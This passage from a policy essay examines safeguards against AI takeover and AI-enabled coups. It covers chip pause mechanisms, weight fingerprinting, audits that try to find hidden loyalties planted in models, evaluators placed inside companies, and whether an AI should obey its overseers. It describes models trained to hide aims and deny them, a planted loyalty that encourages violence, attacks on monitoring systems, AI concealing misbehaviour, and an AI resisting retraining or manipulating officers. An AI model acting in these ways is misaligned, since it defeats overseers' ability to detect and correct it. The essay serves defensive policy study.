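These mechanisms protect people only if factories build what the plans show. If a chip designer or a government hid a second way to control the chips, the public signatures would make people feel safe without protecting them. The Clipper Chip is a relevant warning, because in 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the feature that gave the government access. The comparison fits better here than it did for the AI Kill Switch Act, because the mechanism would be inside the hardware.

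Buterin suggests inspecting chips at random. If 1 per cent had been altered in a way inspectors could recognise, examining 300 would give them about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. Random inspection would not help, however many chips they examined, if every chip contained the same hidden flaw and nobody recognised it. Inspectors from rival countries could check the design independently, since each would have reason to look for a feature that favoured the other.

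The keys would be valuable targets too. A thief would need all three of Buterin's keys to keep chips running without permission, which is much harder than stealing one. But if a body lost its key, or knew that someone had copied it, chips would need a safe way to accept a replacement. Whoever controlled that procedure could replace the real keys with their own. The procedure therefore needs at least as much protection as the original keys, and a different group from the keyholders should probably control it.

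A larger weakness is the number of chips outside the scheme. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, nobody retires old chips, and every chip made after a certain date includes the pause mechanism. One year after that date, half of all computing power would come from older chips. A pause could cut the total by 90 per cent only after more than three years, and by 99 per cent only after more than six and a half. Governments could speed this up by adding the mechanism to existing chips or collecting them in monitored buildings, as the MIRI draft proposes, but both would be far more intrusive.

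Uncovered chips can also make a pause attractive to someone seeking power. Suppose a state secretly holds 2 per cent of the world's AI computing power in chips without the mechanism. If a pause stops 99 per cent of the rest, that state will have about two-thirds of what is still running. Under Buterin's rule, it would need to control only one of the three signatories to start the pause. The all-or-nothing design discourages abuse only if potential abusers depend on the same chips as everyone else.

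Finally, a state that can threaten the staff of all three signatory organisations controls all three keys, however strong the cryptography is. Putting the organisations in rival states would make this harder, but a war between those states could then stop the world's data centres within a week.

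## Which measures inside AI projects and governments reduce both risks?

Limits on chips don't protect against a dangerous AI system that has permission to run. Such a system might have a hidden aim because its training went wrong or because a chief executive planted a secret loyalty in it, and the methods for finding that aim are much the same in both cases. Many of the countermeasures Forethought's researchers propose against AI-enabled coups would therefore also make AI takeover less likely.

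Ambitious people and misaligned AI could also help each other. An AI too weak to take over alone might offer better plans to a general in return for control of his drones. The Spanish conquistadors gained power in the Americas partly by siding with some local peoples against others, and an AI could divide people in the same way. Safeguards that stop the general from seizing power also make him less useful to the AI. These safeguards could also slow the race to build powerful systems, since a company has less reason to cut corners if it doesn't expect the winner to dominate everyone else.

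### Safeguards that work against both

Forethought's researchers want companies to protect a model's weights from tampering, even by their most senior executives. Different teams would handle different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. As soon as training ended, the company would run the weights through a formula that produces a short "fingerprint", then store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so a later check would expose tampering by an engineer or an AI. In July, agents gained access to OpenAI's research cluster, and an AI with that kind of access could alter its successor. The check can't expose a loyalty that somebody added during training, because the original fingerprint would already reflect it.

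Armies need rules about who commands their AI. The researchers suggest that no single person should control enough AI weapons to stage a coup. Human officers could each command a few machines, or orders to large groups of machines could require approval from several people. Autonomous weapons would also have a remote off switch that works regardless of what the AI inside them does. These rules would also limit a misaligned AI, because manipulating one officer would give it control of only the weapons that officer commands. The off switch needs as much protection as the weapons, because someone plotting a coup could use it to disable opposing units.

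Openness about capabilities gives outsiders time to prepare. If they know that a company's unreleased model is exceptionally good at hacking, they can secure their own systems and ask who is using the model. The case for leaving one company undisturbed to solve alignment before its rivals depends on trusting both its leaders' motives and their ability to tell whether they have succeeded.

Companies can also record what people and AI systems do with their models, and review the records later. A single request may look innocent, since people search for software flaws both to repair them and to exploit them. Reviewers can learn more by comparing a user's activity across many sessions with the user's job. But monitoring can fail. METR's *Updates* describe two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers attacked the systems that monitor the companies' own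 AI agents and found new weaknesses each time. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged companies to guard monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. An executive with permission to edit the records could also cover up evidence.

### Can auditors find a hidden aim?

Researchers test audits by planting an aim in a model and asking investigators to find it. In an earlier contest described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams discovered that a model was secretly pursuing high scores from the system that graded it. *AuditBench* is a much larger test, with 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

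The investigator was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, its guesses included the right answer 35.5 per cent of the time. Its best tool, which used another model to write many openings for the suspect model to complete, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examined a model's internal workings did less well.

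Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51 per cent of the time with the easiest group of models and 22 per cent with the hardest. The hardest group had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then been trained more strongly not to confess. For that group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A plotter would presumably choose the training methods that best hide an aim.

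One success relevant to secret loyalties involved some models that praised the work of Anthropic's researchers uncritically but treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this favouritism. When the investigator had the models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who said they worked for Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated people from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

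In a harder test, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. They encouraged action in about 70 per cent of conversations that met these conditions, but in at most 1 per cent of those where the extremism would have helped somebody else.

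The auditors could question the models in various ways but could not look inside them. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew:

| What the auditors knew | Highest detection rate for any fixed technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that triggers this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% |
| Whom it serves, but not what triggers it | 17% |

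The 17 per cent is imprecise because it comes from only 30 responses. An automated auditor did better when it knew both facts, seeing the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its attempts. But the smallest model gave similar responses in 70 per cent of attempts before anyone had trained it to be loyal. An auditor could therefore accuse an innocent company, and a government could use the accusation as a pretext to shut down a rival. Similarly, when Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

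Auditors could test every combination of likely beneficiary and trigger, but the number of tests grows quickly. With 200 beneficiaries, 50 triggers and 20 tests of each combination, they would need 200,000 tests.

Examining the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rate how worrying they were. When an eighth of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When only about 3 per cent did, one of three was. A sample of 100 from the first set would contain about 12 planted conversations on average, so the monitor probably missed more than half of them. But finding even one could prompt an investigation. The researchers also needed tens of thousands of training examples to instil the loyalty, but fewer than a thousand to teach a model to respond to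 a fixed phrase. A flexible loyalty may therefore leave more evidence, although attackers can disguise training data to avoid this kind of check.

These were small models with planted aims, so we can't tell from the results how often auditors would catch a real plot or a misaligned system at a leading company. The results do suggest that a company can't prove much by letting outsiders chat with its model. Forethought's researchers want auditors to see the model's internal workings, training data, training code and the history of changes to that code.

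### Secrecy and shared access

Every outsider who receives secrets is another target for attackers, and an auditor with all that access would know much of what a thief needs to copy the model. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

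A company can keep its weights secret without hiding what its models can do, who uses them or what rules they follow. For military systems and AI research, Forethought's researchers recommend giving the full rules to several outside bodies and publishing a version with sensitive details removed. Many employees, government officials, expert bodies and legislators from every major party should receive such information. Including the opposition matters because a president could easily keep a secret that only his own appointees knew.

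How widely to share the use of a model depends on what it can do:

- Companies should first give powerful hacking tools only to people who secure important systems, with several parties watching how they use them.
- Staff in several teams, as well as auditors, should have the best AI research tools, so that an executive can't create a loyalty too sophisticated for anyone else to detect.
- The public should normally have access to systems that are good at political strategy, because one party could use them to outmanoeuvre everybody else.
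- Few people should have access to weapons research, but more than one government body should supervise it.

People who fear misaligned AI may still object to releasing strategic systems widely, because each new user is another person a misaligned system could manipulate. A company can reduce this danger by keeping the weights private, so that it can still withdraw the model.

### One project or several?

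Merging a country's leading AI projects could end the race between them and free up money for safety. The merged project could also spend more on stopping foreign spies from stealing its models and on stopping the models from escaping. Forethought's researchers accept these advantages, but think a badly designed merger could make a coup much more likely. Outsiders would fall so far behind that they could not check the project's work. The project's own audits would be unreliable, because the AI systems doing the auditing might have the same secret loyalty as the system they were examining. With no competitors, the project would also have less reason to let anyone else use its best models.

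The two fears lead to different answers about how many AI projects there should be. Suppose, for illustration, that each project independently has a 5 per cent chance of building an AI with a dangerous hidden aim. With three projects instead of one, the chance that at least one does so rises to about 14 per cent, but the chance that at least two do is below 1 per cent. One project is safer if a single escaped system could cause a catastrophe, but three are much safer if a plotter would need to corrupt two of the three companies that supply an army.

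The projects would not really be independent, because companies copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. They may therefore share the same faults, which would weaken the protection from having several projects. Merging the American projects might not end the race. The companies would stop competing with one another, but China might respond by speeding up its own project.

If a government merges the projects anyway, Forethought's researchers propose that legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the merged project. They would also let several organisations sell access to the models it trained, and bar any official from making major decisions alone. Requiring every project to meet the same security and testing standards would be less drastic than a merger. The race would continue, but companies could not gain an advantage by neglecting those standards.

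### Should an AI obey its overseer?

People who fear misaligned AI want it to be corrigible, so that they can correct it or shut it down, while people who fear abusive overseers want it to refuse to help a tyrant. These demands can be compatible, because corrigibility doesn't have to mean obeying every order. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd can still hand over his rifle when an officer relieves him of duty. An AI could likewise decline a task, say that it was declining, and let people switch it off.

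Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not undermine people's ability to correct or stop it, and should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command that places the company's rules above its customers' instructions. That could keep a customer from overriding those rules, but a chief executive who could secretly rewrite them would have more power than any customer.

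*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that developers build AI agents that refuse to break the law, whoever gives the order. This has a clear advantage over letting each company decide what counts as illegitimate, since legislators write the laws and courts interpret them in public. Forethought's researchers also recommend that AI follow the law, but they point out that some steps towards a coup, such as planting a secret loyalty, may be legal. They would therefore prohibit planting secret loyalties separately. A faction that had captured the legislature could also legalize its next steps.

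An AI also needs some way to interpret unclear laws. Forethought's researchers consider three:

- It could follow what the authors of a rule intended, but they might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text.
- It could predict how a court or committee would rule and obey that, but then the committee could stage a coup. Today, if a supreme court suddenly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, soldiers would probably ignore it.
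- It could decide for itself what a reasonable reading was, but it might accept a loophole that any sensible person would reject.

They don't choose between these. Their firmest advice is to test AI systems and their rules on a huge number of unusual cases before anyone relies on them.

Suppose, then, that an AI refuses to take part in a coup but never resists being stopped or changed. A plotter could still get round it:

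| Order | Response | What the plotter could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on the protesters | The AI refuses and says why | Use people or another AI |
| Shut down | It shuts down | Switch off every unit that refuses and keep those that obey |
| Accept retraining | It does not resist | Train it to obey him |
| Help to build a more obedient successor | It refuses | Find engineers who will |

An AI can refuse to help a coup and still accept shutdown, but its refusal may only delay the plotter. The biggest gap is retraining, because the plotter could train the AI to comply. An AI that blocked retraining to protect its principles would be harder for a tyrant to use. But it would also be impossible to correct if those principles were wrong, and a misaligned AI would have the same reason to protect its own aims. People therefore have to guard against misuse of retraining, for example by requiring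 several officials to approve it and letting outside evaluators see what changed. Shutting down many military systems at once might also require several approvals, though this would slow the response if the systems rebelled.

Even passive refusal gives AI some power, since AI systems that did most of an army's work could settle a constitutional crisis by refusing one side's orders. A misaligned AI could also call a lawful order illegitimate because it interfered with the AI's plans. Developers can limit this danger by ruling out lies, sabotage and any attempt to take control, and by making sure people can take over any task the AI refuses.

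False refusals would create pressure to remove the safeguard. Suppose an army's AI receives a million orders a year, ten of which are part of a coup. If it refuses nine of those ten but also wrongly refuses one lawful order in 10,000, it will make about 109 refusals, only nine of them justified. Officers would soon learn that most refusals were mistakes and might demand the power to override them. The federal appeals court accepted a similar concern when it upheld the Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic. If legislators decided in advance which orders military AI must refuse, commanders could plan for the refusals, and neither the supplier nor the president would set the rules alone.

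Writing good rules won't make AI systems follow them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often acknowledged that the attack was wrong. A disloyal model might also seem principled. The models that Lamerton and Roger built had learned to refuse extremists who favoured other politicians, so they would have looked safe in a test that used only those politicians. Auditors should therefore repeat each test, changing who would benefit.

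Forethought's researchers would have AI systems refuse requests for help with a coup and also alert independent people. This could expose a plot at a company with few human employees left. But a misaligned system could use alerts to discredit the people trying to restrain it. People should therefore investigate each alert, and the AI should not be able to choose who receives it or act on it alone.

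### Employees who report abuse

Human employees can report both a chief executive's plot and a model that hides its aims. Forethought's researchers recommend secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation, in case other transparency measures fail. Employees need more than one place to report, because a captured agency might ignore a report or pass it to the people accused. They could also go to a court, an inspector outside the agency or legislators from both parties. The law could protect employees who report to any of these without permitting anyone to publish a model's weights.

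Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation is less useful if nobody realises that what employees have seen is important, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. Whistleblowers may also become rarer as AI systems replace staff, which is a reason to keep people in charge of different stages of training even when AI systems could do all the work.

### Who chooses the auditors?

Outside auditors could notice what employees miss or are afraid to report. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access much like that of its own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* traces the arrangement to a September essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI has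 promised something similar.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Anthropic chooses the evaluators at each one.

| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity group SecureBio | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, but with some redactions |
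| Third, so far only METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Much the same as the second level |

Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. Withholding model architecture is understandable because a rival would value it, but this could make a full search for secret loyalties harder if the restriction also covers parts of the training code.

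These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said nobody should treat its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, partly because it was all done under confidentiality agreements. The new terms are also better than what the companies first wanted. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers published, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open, according to NDTV.

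METR has already disagreed with a company in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its assessment of the risks from automated AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model, and the sample was too small to reveal much about the overall risk. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the unredacted text and assessed whether the company's redactions were justified.

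But METR still depends on the companies. It takes no payment for these reviews, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must not own shares in the developer or receive funding from it. METR can cover its costs in other ways, and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but donors can't give it access to Claude's internal systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies affected METR's work. METR let participants withdraw quietly from that pilot and was relatively reluctant to challenge redactions. Some supporting details were left out of the report without a note to readers.

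Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in large banks, UA.News reports. Unlike Anthropic, a bank doesn't choose its inspectors or decide whether they can stay. An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 can make outside review a legal duty, so a company can't simply end it after an unwelcome report. But a company that selects its own auditor can still look for a lenient one. Having the state assign auditors, an idea from California's panel, would protect better against a dishonest company, but a captured state agency could then send its allies to inspect an opponent's firm. Having an independent body draw auditors at random from an approved list would give both the company and the agency less control over the choice, provided neither could decide who was on the list.

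The people who choose evaluators should also require them to report urgent dangers to more than one authority. Evaluators could report immediately to a regulator and to legislators from both parties, then publish what they safely could. Telling only the chief executive would be useless if he had planted a secret loyalty in the system, and publishing a report months later would not stop a system that had already escaped. If a company expelled the evaluators, that should become public at once, because it might be the first warning to outsiders.

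METR's staff inside Anthropic can do little to prevent abuse by the government. Once a department has bought a model, its officials decide how to use it, and METR's staff can't see the orders those officials give. An evaluator inside a military AI project would need a security clearance, which the executive could revoke. A legislature could reduce this dependence on the executive by appointing its own cleared inspectors and giving them a legal right to enter the project and question its staff.
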